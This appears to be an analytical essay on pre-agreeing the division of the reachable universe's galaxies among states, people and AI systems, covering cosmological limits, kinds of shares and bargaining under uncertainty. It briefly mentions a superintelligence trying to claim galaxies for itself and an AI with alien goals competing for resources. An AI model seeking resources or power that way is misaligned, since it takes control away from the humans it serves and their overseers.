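# Dividing the universe's resources in advance, and whether the division would last

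## What there is to divide, and when it stops growing

Some writers on the long-term future propose that humanity decide early who will own which parts of the universe beyond Earth. States, companies, people and AI systems would agree on their shares before anyone can use them or knows who will end up strongest. In the simplest case, two parties, such as rival powers, take a current map of the sky, draw a plane through the Milky Way, and sign a treaty that gives each of them every galaxy on one side. Neither could launch a craft toward any of those galaxies for centuries, and the craft would then need millions of years to arrive.

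Such a treaty is meant to avoid a fight later. While the total is growing, every party can have more each year without taking from the others, but once growth ends, a party can gain only by taking from another. The proposals assume that this creates a real danger of war, and that agreeing on shares beforehand would reduce it. Whether the plan makes sense depends first on two questions of physics, which are how much there is to divide and whether the total really stops growing.

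A party to such a treaty is anyone who receives a share or has to respect one. That could be a state, a company, a person, humanity as a whole, or an AI system. The AI could be a superintelligence, meaning one far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A superintelligence might do in years the research that would take people centuries, so growth would end sooner. It might also try to claim the galaxies for itself. In *Long-term consequences of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist S. Jay Olson (2016) repeats an argument that such a system would tend to gather resources whatever its goal, unless its designers took care to prevent it.

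### How far anyone can go

Space is expanding, and the farther away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes. Gravity holds single galaxies and clusters together, so the Milky Way will keep its neighbours in the Local Group, which has about 55 galaxies. Everything beyond the group is moving away. Astronomers have known since the late 1990s that the expansion is speeding up, and dark energy is their name for whatever causes this. In the standard model of cosmology, the density of dark energy never changes, and the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years.

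To see why this limits travel, picture a map on which the galaxies stay put and only the scale changes. A craft leaves now at almost the speed of light. In its first year it covers nearly one light year on the map. By the time space has doubled in size, the gaps are twice as wide, and a year of flight counts for only half a light year on the map. After the next doubling it counts for a quarter. Olson writes the map distance covered by time t as

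r(t) = ∫ v dt′ / a(t′), taken from now until t,

where v is the speed of travel and a(t′) is the size of space relative to today. If a doubles every 12 billion years, each 12-billion-year leg of the journey adds half as much as the leg before, and a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never adds up to more than one. The craft flies forever and still never passes a certain circle on the map.

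Pure doubling would put that circle 17.3 billion light years away. Space is now expanding somewhat faster than it eventually will, which brings the limit slightly closer. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts it at 16.5 billion light years, and Olson, using slightly different measurements, puts it at 16.7 billion. Ord named the region inside it the affectable universe, meaning everything that a spacecraft leaving now at nearly the speed of light could ever reach. It holds less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe. Cosmologists call its edge the event horizon. According to Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, the light reaching us from galaxies now crossing that horizon has stretched to about 2.8 times its original wavelength. We can still see these galaxies through telescopes as they looked billions of years ago, but nothing that leaves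 today will reach them.

Ord calculated the number of galaxies inside by multiplying the volume by an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years. The result was about 17.5 billion, which he rounded up to 20 billion because the density is so uncertain. The number of stars is between 10²¹ and 10²³. Even with a number near the bottom of that range, *If the stars were given out today* calculates that there are about 4.4 million stars for every dollar of the world's present wealth.

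*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives a lower figure, partly because it models probes that get one push at launch and then coast, losing speed as space expands. It also counts only bright galaxies, at less than half the density Ord used.

| Launch speed | Farthest reach while coasting | Bright galaxies in range |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 4.0 billion light years | 116 million |
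| 80% of light speed | 7.6 billion light years | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | 13.3 billion light years | 4.13 billion |

(The galaxy counts are about a tenth higher than the stated distances and density imply, which makes no difference at this level of precision.) Stopping on the way helps the slower probes a lot. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86% farther if it stops every billion years to build up speed again. This gives it access to roughly six times the volume, and therefore six times as many galaxies.

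Energy is hardly a constraint. The six hours in Armstrong and Sandberg's title are how long the Sun takes to give off enough energy to send a pair of fusion-powered probes to every galaxy in the 80% row. This assumes a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and copy itself. With a 500-tonne machine, the time rises to 11,400 years, which is still negligible on this scale. Dust is the weak point. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that getting beyond the Local Group at all would become a problem if space held ten times as many large grains as they assumed.

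Waiting reduces the resources available to divide, but very slowly. Each year the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by one light year, which removes about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of the total. A delay of a thousand years loses about one part in 5 million, a million years about 0.02%, and 100 million years about 2%. For a billion years, Ord's table gives 20%, though the same formula yields about 17%. After 10 billion years, about 80% is gone. Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the craft faster by even one part in 5 billion. Rivals afraid of arriving second may still want to hurry, but the signatories of a treaty would have no physical reason to rush, even if negotiations took a thousand years.

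Ord's 20 billion galaxies are an upper limit, and the usable total could be much smaller. About 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas so thin that collecting it may be hopeless. Other civilisations may also own part of the rest. Olson calculated what would follow if astronomers spotted another civilisation just beginning to spread, and found that almost any plausible sighting would mean a smaller final territory for humanity. If two such civilisations were in view and travel was faster than about three quarters of light speed, humanity could well be blocked in every direction.

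### Two ways to grow

A party can do more with the matter it has, or it can get more matter.

Technology can still improve a lot before it reaches the limits set by physics. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Dropping matter into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass, by Ord's figure, and the maximum is 100%, since a kilogram contains a fixed amount of energy. Going from starlight to complete conversion would multiply a party's energy by more than a thousand, but this can happen only once. Technological maturity is the state in which a civilisation has developed nearly every useful technology that physics allows. Sandberg models it by assuming that a mature civilisation can automate anything that happens in nature and can turn mass into energy at will. After that, research adds almost nothing. Nobody knows when we would reach that state. Armstrong and Sandberg, writing in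 2013, allowed "the next few millennia" for the self-copying machines and the AI in their design, and superintelligence could shorten that considerably.

Computing is a partial exception. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy in the cold, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that a civilisation that waited 500 billion years could do about a trillion times as much computing with the same energy, if hardware can work at such temperatures. Ord also calculates that the gain runs out after about 1.4 trillion years. So matter may keep becoming more useful long after invention has stopped, though the amount of it is still limited.

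Growth at a steady percentage has to end very early, whatever the technology, because new matter can't be reached fast enough to sustain it. Humanity uses about 12 trillion watts. If that rose by 2% a year, it would equal the whole output of the Sun in about 1,600 years, and the output of every star in the affectable universe in about 3,900. In 3,900 years, light travels only a small fraction of the way across the Milky Way.

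It gives way to growth with the cube of time. A frontier that moves outward in all directions at speed v encloses, after a time t, a sphere of volume (4/3)πv³t³. Doubling the time multiplies the volume by eight, but the yearly growth rate is only 3/t, which is 0.3% after a thousand years and 0.0003% after a million. The cube is an upper limit, because the expansion of space makes the frontier fall further and further behind vt on a map that expands with space. Travelling at the speed of light, a civilisation would get to half of the galaxies it can ever reach within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. About 150 billion years from now, not even light will be able to cross from the Local Group to the next group of galaxies, and no new matter will come in after that.

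Technology may therefore stop advancing within centuries or millennia, while expansion keeps adding new galaxies for tens of billions of years. Those later gains probably would not do much to keep the peace. A party whose holdings grow by three parts in a million each year would hardly notice the growth, and a party surrounded by other people's territory would not grow at all. So any danger from stagnation could begin soon after technological maturity.

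The supply of new matter may also never stop. Ord's limit assumes that dark energy stays constant, and the evidence for that has weakened. In *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) combined the full Dark Energy Survey with other measurements and found a 3.0 sigma deviation from constant dark energy. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a deviation that large about once in 370 tries, and physicists normally require 5 sigma to claim a discovery. A catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars provides similar evidence, as Lea (2026) reported in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*.

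The limit would disappear only if the acceleration ended, and dark energy could change without ending it. *Dark energy from string theory* (2026), a review, proves that an expanding universe that eventually slows down has no event horizon. *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) describes such a model, in which the acceleration ends between 27 and 92 billion years from now, though those dates are a long extrapolation from the recent past. In such a universe there would always be another galaxy to go to. Ord doubts that this would mean unlimited resources, since most matter may have decayed before anyone arrived, and a civilisation that spreads without limit eventually runs into others doing the same. For the first few billion years, a settler would see little difference between this universe and one that keeps accelerating.

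### When one party's gain is another's loss

Suppose several parties hold amounts x₁, x₂ and so on of a resource, and together they hold all of it, a total of R. If R is fixed, the division is zero-sum, meaning that the changes in their holdings always add up to zero (Δx₁ + Δx₂ + … = 0). One party can then gain only what the others together lose. While R is growing, the changes add up to more than zero, and every party can gain at once.

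By this definition, whether the division is zero-sum for the two powers with their map depends on what each cares about. The number of galaxies that anyone can ever reach is already finite and, in the standard model, only shrinks, while the number that someone has reached grows. A power that cares about its income over the next century can therefore expect growth and be relaxed about the treaty, but one that cares only about what it will own in the end is in a zero-sum division on the day it signs.

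That is true of matter, but not necessarily of welfare. Suppose two powers each hold 50 nearby galaxies and 50 distant ones. One wants to keep its people in touch with one another, so it values a near galaxy at 3 and a far one at 1. The other wants solitude and values them the other way round. Each power's holdings are worth 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200 to it. If they swap so that the first holds all the near galaxies and the second all the far ones, each still has 100 galaxies, but those galaxies are now worth 300 to it. Both powers are 50% better off, with no new matter.

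The swap works only because the two powers want different things. Two powers that both want as many galaxies as possible, and don't care which, have nothing to exchange, so welfare is as zero-sum for them as matter is. Even the powers in the example can make no further deals after the swap, because neither can gain more except at the other's expense. They still share an interest in avoiding war, which would use up matter they both want. It is a separate and harder question whether that interest is enough to make a stronger power keep a promise it made while everyone was still growing.

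## What a share can be a share of

The two powers with the map are called North and South here, after their sides of the plane. Their treaty gives each of them places, but North could instead have asked for 10 billion galaxies wherever they are, half of everything that anyone ever reaches, half the light of the stars, or half the say in one plan that both powers carry out. These options look much the same at signing, but they give North different things when something turns out differently from what the powers expected.

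A share can be a fixed quantity of matter or energy, or a fraction of whatever turns out to exist. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), for instance, suggests that everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which could mean between a million and 100 million stars, depending on where in Ord's range the true number lies. A share can also be particular regions on a map, or a flow, which is an amount per year, such as part of a star's light but not the star itself. Finally, a share can be a weight, which is how much one party's wishes count in a plan that a single decision-maker, such as an AI that the parties build together, carries out for all of them.

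The table shows who loses under each kind of share in four cases.

| Kind of share | The total is half as large | Some regions take billions of years longer to reach | One party copies its members | A new kind of party appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantity | Whoever gets the remainder | Whoever has to accept distant galaxies | The last claimants, if each head has a claim | The newcomer, unless something is left over |
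| Fraction | Everyone, in proportion | Nobody, if it applies to each region separately | Everyone else, if each head has a claim | The newcomer, or everyone a little |
| Named places | Owners of the missing places | Owners of far places | Rivals for places still free | The newcomer, or whoever has to move |
| Flow | Nobody, if the source is the Sun | Owners of light from stars that burn out first | Everyone else, if each head has a claim | The newcomer, who has to rent |
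| Weight | Whoever expected a larger total | Depends on the plan | Everyone else, if each head has a vote | The newcomer, whose weight is zero |

### If there is half as much

Estimates of the total vary widely. *A Map of the Universe* (2003) put the number of stars our radio signals will ever pass at about 2 × 10²¹, and the top of Ord's range is 50 times that number.

Suppose that North and South expect 20 billion galaxies and agree that North should have a quarter of them. They can write this down as 5 billion galaxies or as 25%, with the rest going to South. Here is what each power ends up with, in billions of galaxies:

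| Total | North, fixed quantity | South | North, fraction | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (as expected) | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 40 | 5 | 35 | 10 | 30 |

If the total halves, North still gets its full fixed quantity, and South loses two thirds of what it expected. If both hold fractions instead, each loses half. If the total falls to 4 billion galaxies, North can't get the quantity it was promised even if South gets nothing.

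North may still be right to want the fixed quantity. If it has diminishing returns, and 5 billion galaxies would give it nearly everything it wants, a shortfall would hurt it much more than a windfall would help. If South has linear values, so that twice as many galaxies are always worth twice as much to it, it cares only about the average outcome and can take on the risk in return for a slightly higher average.

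If shares are named places, each owner's loss depends on where the missing galaxies were. If galaxies are half as common as astronomers thought, every owner loses about half. But the total would also halve if the limit of travel were 13.1 billion light years away instead of 16.5 billion, because volume grows with the cube of distance. Owners whose places lay beyond the new limit would then lose everything, and the others nothing. North and South would share that loss equally, since their border runs through the Milky Way. If another civilisation already held the northern sky, North would bear the whole loss.

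A weight behaves least like a portion. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two parties who build one machine to act for both. The obvious design is to have the machine maximise

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ measure how much each party likes the outcome and the weights w₁ and w₂ never change. Critch proved that when the parties hold different beliefs, fixed weights can leave both worse off than they need to be. A better machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that this party had assigned to whatever the machine then observes. In effect, the parties bet against each other, and whoever predicted better gets more of a say.

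In Critch's example, Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to their robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. An even split gives each of them 20. If Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet.

Suppose North is 80% sure that there are 20 billion galaxies, and South is 80% sure that there are only 10 billion. They start with equal weights and value galaxies as Alice and Bob value cake, so half of whatever exists is worth 20 and all of it is worth 30. There turn out to be 10 billion. The machine multiplies North's weight by 0.2 and South's by 0.8, so South's wishes now count four times as much as North's. Giving South everything scores 0.8 × 30 = 24, against 20 for an even split, so North gets nothing. North had signed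 willingly because, by its own estimate, it had an 80% chance of getting everything. If both had linear values, even a tiny difference in weight would give one of them the whole universe.

Critch's proof assumes that each party knows what the other believes. In practice a party might gain by misreporting its beliefs, and Critch lists this among the unsolved problems.

### Regions that take billions of years to reach

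Many of the galaxies within reach are tens of billions of years away, even at the speed of light. A promise of a million galaxies is therefore worth little unless it specifies which ones, since whoever has to deliver them can keep the near ones and hand over the distant ones. Promising a fraction of each region, allocated as craft arrive there, avoids this problem because all the parties wait equally long. But a party with a quarter of every galaxy would border rivals in all of them, whereas a quarter made up of whole galaxies could be a single block.

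If each share is a named place, someone has to own the far regions. That owner gets nothing for billions of years and may then have trouble keeping what arrives. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, the inhabitants of nearby galaxies may not learn of it for millions of years.

Some parties might not mind the wait, and *Stratified Utopia* (Nardo, 2025) bases its division on this. Its parties are sets of values, and one person can hold several. Ordinary values, such as raising children or partying at the weekend, need only human-scale resources and concern people and places nearby. Other values, such as wanting as much wellbeing as possible, are linear in resources, and it doesn't matter where or when those resources are used. Nardo therefore divides space into shells around Earth. The innermost holds today's world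 without extreme poverty or factory farming. Farther out, people live for centuries, and beyond them are people with mechanical bodies and people in simulations. The outermost shell may contain nobody, only matter arranged to produce as much as possible of what is good according to the most demanding values.

Nardo's numerical example is a stronger version of the previous section's swap between near and far galaxies. Under ordinary values, all nearby resources together are worth 100 and all distant ones 1. Under linear values, these figures are reversed. If each side starts with half of everything, each has 50 + 0.5 = 50.5, but if each takes the region it prefers, each has 100. Two standard formulas from bargaining theory select this second outcome. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same proportion of the most it could have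 gained.

Another way to separate these values would be to divide by time, with the first million years for ordinary life and everything afterwards for the other values. Nardo prefers dividing by distance, because a division by time would require the people alive at the deadline to give up Earth.

Nardo estimates the probability of something like this future at only about 5%, the product of four guesses: 75% that resources go to whoever values them most, 50% that both sorts of values have comparable influence when the division happens, 45% that their holders still want different regions by then, and 30% that the division lasts. People with ordinary values could easily start competing for the far regions. For example, someone who tells a superintelligence to make as much money as possible, for whatever purpose, has in effect told it to acquire distant galaxies.

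Some values also conflict however far apart the people who hold them live. One reader of *Stratified Utopia* imagined a person who sees wild nature as full of suffering and another for whom a fully AI-managed environment would be torture, and concluded that "they just can't compromise". Nardo replied that people who are horrified by suffering in nature usually care about how much suffering there is, so they would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. That helps only if the owners of the distant galaxies create no suffering there. A person who minds suffering wherever it happens is worse off even if it happens 10 billion light years away in someone else's share.

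Nardo admitted to having no good answer for people who cannot accept any suffering on Earth, but thought such values were rare. Disputes over holy sites are more common, and giving either side extra galaxies would not resolve them. For example, some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Temple on Jerusalem's Temple Mount, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were removed to make way for it.

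### Splitting sunlight

A share can be a share of the Sun's output, which is already available. One scheme from 2026 would give every person a right to one nine-billionth of it. People whose solar panels collected more than their share would have to rent shares from others, and everyone else would owe nothing. Each owner would enter a price in a central database. The state would then match the collector with the cheapest available share and send a bill, say for $283, with 30 days to pay because messages between the outer planets are slow. The rent would serve as a basic income for people who can no longer earn a living in an economy that mostly runs on machines in orbit.

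A slice is about 43 quadrillion watts, or more than 2,000 times what humanity uses today. Earth fills only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun (MIRI, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, 2024), so one person's slice is about a quarter of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Owning a slice would not protect the sunlight that reaches Earth, however. Collectors could pay all the rent they owe and still leave Earth in the dark, and those in tight orbits would shade those farther out. The scheme would need heavy extra fees for blocking the light of an inhabited planet. Starting it too early could also do harm, because a company that captured 1% of the Sun's light today would make energy cheap for everyone, and rent would discourage it.

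Astronomers know the Sun's output well, so bad news about distant galaxies would not shrink anyone's share of sunlight. The danger is that someone takes the Sun itself. *On Eating the Sun* argues that sufficiently difficult computations would require dismantling it for energy. A party that could convert all the Sun's matter into energy would get over a thousand times as much as all the shares of sunlight together will ever deliver. People who own only sunlight would have no claim to that energy, so a treaty about sunlight also has to settle who owns the Sun.

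Other stars fall outside the scheme, so settlers are free to use them. Extending the scheme to distant galaxies would often grant rights to stars that would burn out before a craft arrived, because a star like the Sun shines for only about 10 billion years.

### When a party copies itself

Giving each person a one nine-billionth share works only while there are about nine billion people. An AI system or a simulated brain could copy itself as fast as someone supplied the hardware. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that population growth that would take humans centuries could then happen in a fraction of a lifetime. If one simulated person makes a billion copies and the law counts each as a person, every share shrinks to one ten-billionth. The copies then hold 10% of the Sun, and everyone else has lost 10% of their original share.

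A fixed share promised to each person doesn't shrink in this way, but the shares run out. If every new mind could claim a quadrillionth of the universe, one mind and its copies could claim all of it after 50 doublings, leaving nothing for anyone who came later. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal basic income would need limits on reproduction much sooner with digital minds than with humans. Copying also undermines voting, including votes on the weights in a joint plan. Once someone can mass-produce minds that support any cause, either the voting rule or the copying has to change.

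Cloning threatens only the division of places that have no owner yet, since a clone has no claim to somebody else's galaxy. *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026) suggests allotting everything within 1,000 light years now and leaving each later shell of the same thickness to a future contest or civic process. A reader objected that people could break that process by cloning themselves, perhaps in secret. The author proposed counting all clones of one entity as a single entity.

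Under that rule the clones bear the loss, because a million of them would have to live on one person's share. This might be fair if the clones are all the same person, but Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether a copy is a new person. They also expect economic pressure to delete and replace digital minds whenever a better edition comes out, which could give the short-lived minds an especially strong claim to resources for a longer life. The rule is also easy to evade, because a party can produce descendants that share its goals but are not quite clones.

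Giving shares to whole groups removes the incentive to copy citizens. If North copied each of its citizens a trillion times, it would still own only half the sky, and each citizen would have less.

### When a new kind of party appears

Copies belong to a party that signed the agreement, but a newcomer might be a type of AI that nobody foresaw. The dead might also count, since Bostrom and Shulman think it plausible that past generations should get some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation. If the existing shares add up to everything, newcomers get nothing unless someone gives something up. This is fairly easy if shares are fractions. To give a newcomer 10%, every other party keeps nine tenths of its share, so a half becomes 45%. If shares are named places, somebody has to hand over particular galaxies, where people may already live.

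Another civilisation would already hold galaxies of its own. Nardo cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity meets others after 200 million to 2 billion years and ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even 30 million is only 0.15% of Ord's 20 billion. A promise to give North 5 billion galaxies would then be impossible to keep, and trying to keep it would leave South with nothing. A 25% share would still give North up to 7.5 million.

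A newcomer has no weight in a joint plan at first, so the plan serves it only as far as the existing parties care about it. Choosing a weight for it is hard because preferences have no common unit. Multiplying all of a party's utilities by a thousand changes none of its choices, so its choices alone can't show how strongly it wants something compared with other parties. Shulman and Bostrom note that methods designed to give every set of preferences an equal say could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person. The parties could set weights by bargaining power instead, but a newcomer with no power would then get no weight.

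## Why agree before the winner is known

North and South have a reason to agree on a division now instead of waiting until one of them is ready to launch. Neither knows which of them will be stronger by then, and each would like insurance against being the weaker one. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply this reasoning to the United States and China. Each country could promise that, if it wins the race to superintelligence, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should want this deal because a guaranteed 20% of power and resources is worth more to either country than a 20% chance of getting everything.

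The parties must be uncertain who will win and have diminishing returns, so that their first galaxies matter more to them than their last. It helps if the total is about to grow so much that they give up little by sharing, and if fighting or racing would waste part of what everyone wants. They also have to sign before somebody wins, because the winner would have no reason to sign.

### What the insurance is worth

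Suppose a power values resources at the square root of their amount, so that four times as much is only twice as good. If having everything is worth 1, a 20% chance of everything is worth 0.2. A guaranteed 4% is worth the same, since √0.04 = 0.2, so the power should prefer any guaranteed share above 4% to the gamble. A guaranteed 20% is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, which is more than twice as good as the gamble. In general, a chance p of getting everything is worth the same as a guaranteed share of p².

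If a party's values are linear, a 20% chance of everything is worth exactly as much to it as a guaranteed 20%, so insurance has no value. Some parties would even prefer to gamble. If a party mainly wants to dominate the others, its value might grow with the square of its share, and then only a guarantee above 45% would beat the 20% chance. A leader who cares only about being the strongest would get no benefit from a guaranteed fifth.

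Most people probably get diminishing returns from extra galaxies at this scale. A fifth of Ord's 20 billion galaxies is 4 billion, and 4% is 800 million. It is hard to think of an ordinary wish that 4 billion galaxies would satisfy and 800 million would not. Governments are harder to judge, because they often care about their position relative to a rival.

If two powers agreed in advance that the winner would give the loser a fifth of the resources, they would get most of the benefit of an even split, because most of that benefit comes from not ending up with nothing. Say that North and South are equally likely to win, and each values a share of the resources at the square root of its size. If the winner takes everything, each power's prospects are worth as much as a guaranteed 25%. An even split guarantees each 50%. If the winner keeps 80% and the loser gets 20%, each has an expected value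 of 0.5 × √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 0.67, which is as good as a guaranteed 45%.

The range of deals both sides would accept shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. The table shows the shares for North that both powers would prefer to a winner-takes-all contest.

| North's chance of winning | Least that North would accept | Most that South would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 64% | 96% |
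| 95% | 90.25% | 99.75% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A clear favourite still has a reason to sign. Forethought argues that for a leading country that wants to slow down without losing its lead, 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. But once the favourite's chance of winning reaches 95%, South can't hope for even a tenth of the resources, and at 100% there is nothing left to negotiate.

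### Bargaining while there is still leverage

Something similar can happen inside a country. As Forethought points out, nearly all Americans might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it becomes clear who could gain that much power from AI, those people will do more to keep it, and it will be too late for restrictions.

Interests also form around resources that people have started to use. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes limiting use to one eighth of the solar system's resources. If the space economy grew by 3.5% a year, about as fast as iron use has grown since the Industrial Revolution began, it would reach that limit after 400 years. It would double every 20 years, so three more doublings, or 60 years, would use up the other seven eighths. The paper argues for agreeing on the limit in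 principle long before use reaches it, since agreement may be far easier while nobody has much to lose by it.

Some parties already know they will not win. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson proposes a plan for countries such as the UK, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He thinks American companies will probably develop superintelligence, and that the US could then produce about 99% of the world's output. These countries can't offer the US insurance against losing to them, but they can affect whether the US beats China, because they supply chips and the machines that make them.

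Davidson proposes that they use this leverage in two stages. First they would preserve it by insisting on access to the best AI on the same terms as American buyers, hosting data centres, investing in AI companies, and being willing to sell to China if the US refused. Then they would use it to demand that American superintelligence be unable to help anyone crush them. The longer they wait, the further ahead the US will be and the less their help will matter.

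They might be able to ask for a large share of the winnings. Suppose that losing their chips would cut the US chance of winning from 80% to 60%, and that the US has linear values. The US would then gain by promising them any share less than a quarter of its winnings to keep the chips, since an 80% chance of three quarters is worth as much as a 60% chance of everything. Once the US has won, the chips would give them no bargaining power.

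One reader replied that playing both sides would "just lead to chaos" and that the plan was too likely to fail badly. Davidson also concedes that alerting the middle powers to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner. The plan concerns sovereignty and access to technology rather than galaxies, but it shows a weakness in the insurance argument, which offers very little to parties with a negligible chance of winning. Those parties, which may include most of the world's countries, need something that the likely winners want.

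### When the total is about to multiply

Growth gives even a likely winner a reason to be generous. The engineer Eric Drexler made this argument in a 2018 talk and later in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is Pareto-preferred if at least one party gains and nobody loses, and Drexler's "Paretotopia" is the range of futures in which everyone gains a great deal.

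If two parties each hold 0.5 and the total grows by 50%, an even split gives each of them 0.75. If one party takes 90%, it gets 1.35, and the other is left with 0.15, less than a third of what it started with. If the total instead grows a thousandfold, an even split gives each party 500. A party that takes 90% gets 900, but the other still gets 100, which is 200 times what it started with.

Drexler measures value by the logarithm of resources, so each doubling is worth the same. In the first case, an even split is worth 0.6 doublings to each party, and taking 90% is worth 1.4, more than twice as much. In the second, an even split is worth 10.0 doublings and taking 90% is worth 10.8, so a party that tries to take 90% risks ten doublings to gain 0.8 more.

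Drexler gives no odds, but they follow from the same numbers, if we assume that a party that tries to take 90% and fails keeps what it started with. With 50% growth, the attempt is worthwhile if it has at least a 41% chance of success. With thousandfold growth, it needs a 92% chance. If the total rose from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's whole output, the attempt would need about a 98% chance. Failure could easily be worse, because a war might destroy what both parties had at the start. Drexler concludes that, once the parties count the risk, trying to grab everything has a negative expected payoff.

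On a logarithmic scale, going from 500 to 900 is worth exactly as much as going from 0.5 to 0.9, so the logarithm alone doesn't make the larger share less attractive. Growth does change how much a party loses if it gets no share at all. Drexler adds the psychological point that most people would care far more about a rise in income from $100,000 to $200,000 than about one from $100 million to $200 million. To the parties today, 500 and 900 both look like unimaginable wealth.

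*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* states explicitly that the argument therefore depends on the parties deciding once, before the growth. If the growth arrives in steps of 50% and the parties renegotiate at each step, they face the small-growth case every time, where a grab needs only a 41% chance of success to be worthwhile. A party that already has its 500 may also value the other's 500 differently, which could affect whether it would keep the bargain.

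More wealth can't satisfy some desires for everyone. Only one person can be in first place, and Drexler admits that a desire for power over others remains a problem however rich everyone becomes. The desire for ordinary status is easier to accommodate. In the talk, Drexler imagines billionaires who stay at the top and build starships, while the poorest people have spacecraft that only reach orbit.

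Leaders also have to believe in the growth before it happens. In 2018, Drexler thought that the technologies policymakers found credible did not overlap with the ones that physics and engineering allowed. He proposed that unofficial experts from rival countries draft agreements for a future their governments did not yet take seriously, so that the governments would have something ready to sign when events discredited the old assumptions.

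### If twice as much is always twice as good

A party with linear values gains nothing from insurance, and growth doesn't make it more generous, because giving away a tenth of a larger total is a larger loss. It may still want a treaty because war destroys resources. Suppose North has an 80% chance of winning a war, South a 20% chance, and both have linear values. If the war destroys nothing, North can expect 80% and South 20%, and no other division is acceptable to both. If the war would destroy a tenth of everything, North can expect only 72% and South 18%. Any peaceful division that gives North between 72% and 82%, and South the rest, is then better for both.

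The waste could be much more than a tenth. Sandberg warns that early conflicts could push parties to use their resources too soon instead of saving them for a colder universe, and estimates that this could reduce the computing they get by a factor of 10³⁰. Ord calculates that waiting increases it by a factor of only about a trillion, so Sandberg's figure may be far too high. Even by Ord's figure, a party that wants as much computing as possible would lose almost all of it by using up its galaxies in an early war.

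There is also an argument that linear parties would get their fair share without any treaty. *The strategy-stealing assumption* discusses a version by Jessica Taylor. Suppose an AI with alien goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans could split into 99 groups, each of which copies whatever the AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the AI, so humans should get 99% of the universe. If this were right, North could turn a quarter of today's resources into a quarter of the galaxies, and it would gain nothing from a treaty that promised it a quarter.

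Taylor's argument is about contests with a fixed total. But when the parties can destroy part of the total, one of them can threaten to do so, and a party that cares more about avoiding destruction can't convincingly make the same threat. In the example with North and South, the tenth they save by staying at peace has to go to somebody. If South seems willing to ruin everything and North does not, South will probably get most of it.

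### When both expect to win

The insurance argument assumes the parties roughly agree about their chances. But rivals are often overconfident. If North and South each believe they have an 80% chance of winning, their expectations add up to 160% of the universe, and an even split may look bad to both.

With square-root values, half of everything is worth √0.5 = 0.71. If each power is 80% sure of winning everything, it values the gamble at 0.8, so both would rather gamble than split evenly. The same is true whenever each is more than 71% sure of winning, or more than 50% sure if values are linear.

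The best agreement in such cases is a bet, like Alice and Bob's on the colour of the cake, that gives more weight to whoever predicted better. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that this departs from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which requires fixed weights but holds only for parties with the same beliefs.

The two powers' best treaty would therefore depend on who wins. If North wins, the treaty multiplies North's weight by 0.8 and South's by 0.2, because these are the probabilities that the two powers gave to that result. With equal starting weights, North's share x is the one that maximises

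0.8√x + 0.2√(1 − x).

The maximum is where x/(1 − x) = (0.8/0.2)² = 16, so North gets 16/17 of everything, or 94%, and South gets 6%. If South wins, the shares are reversed. Before the race, each power expects 0.8 × √0.94 + 0.2 × √0.06 = 0.82, which is as good to it as a guaranteed 68%. Both prefer this to an even split and to having no treaty.

At least one of them has to be wrong. If their chances are actually equal, the treaty is worth as much to each as a guaranteed 37% share, which is less than the 50% from an even split but more than the 25% that having no treaty would be worth. Milder overconfidence does less damage. If each power is 60% sure of winning, the best treaty gives the winner 69% and the loser 31%.

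The result applies only if North knows that South is just as confident and doesn't treat this as a reason for doubt. Critch and Russell expect discussion to reduce the disagreement before the parties sign, and their result applies to whatever remains. Long negotiations could therefore make the treaty more equal if the two powers share what they know about their own AI programmes. They may be unwilling to, because that information is useful to a rival in a race.

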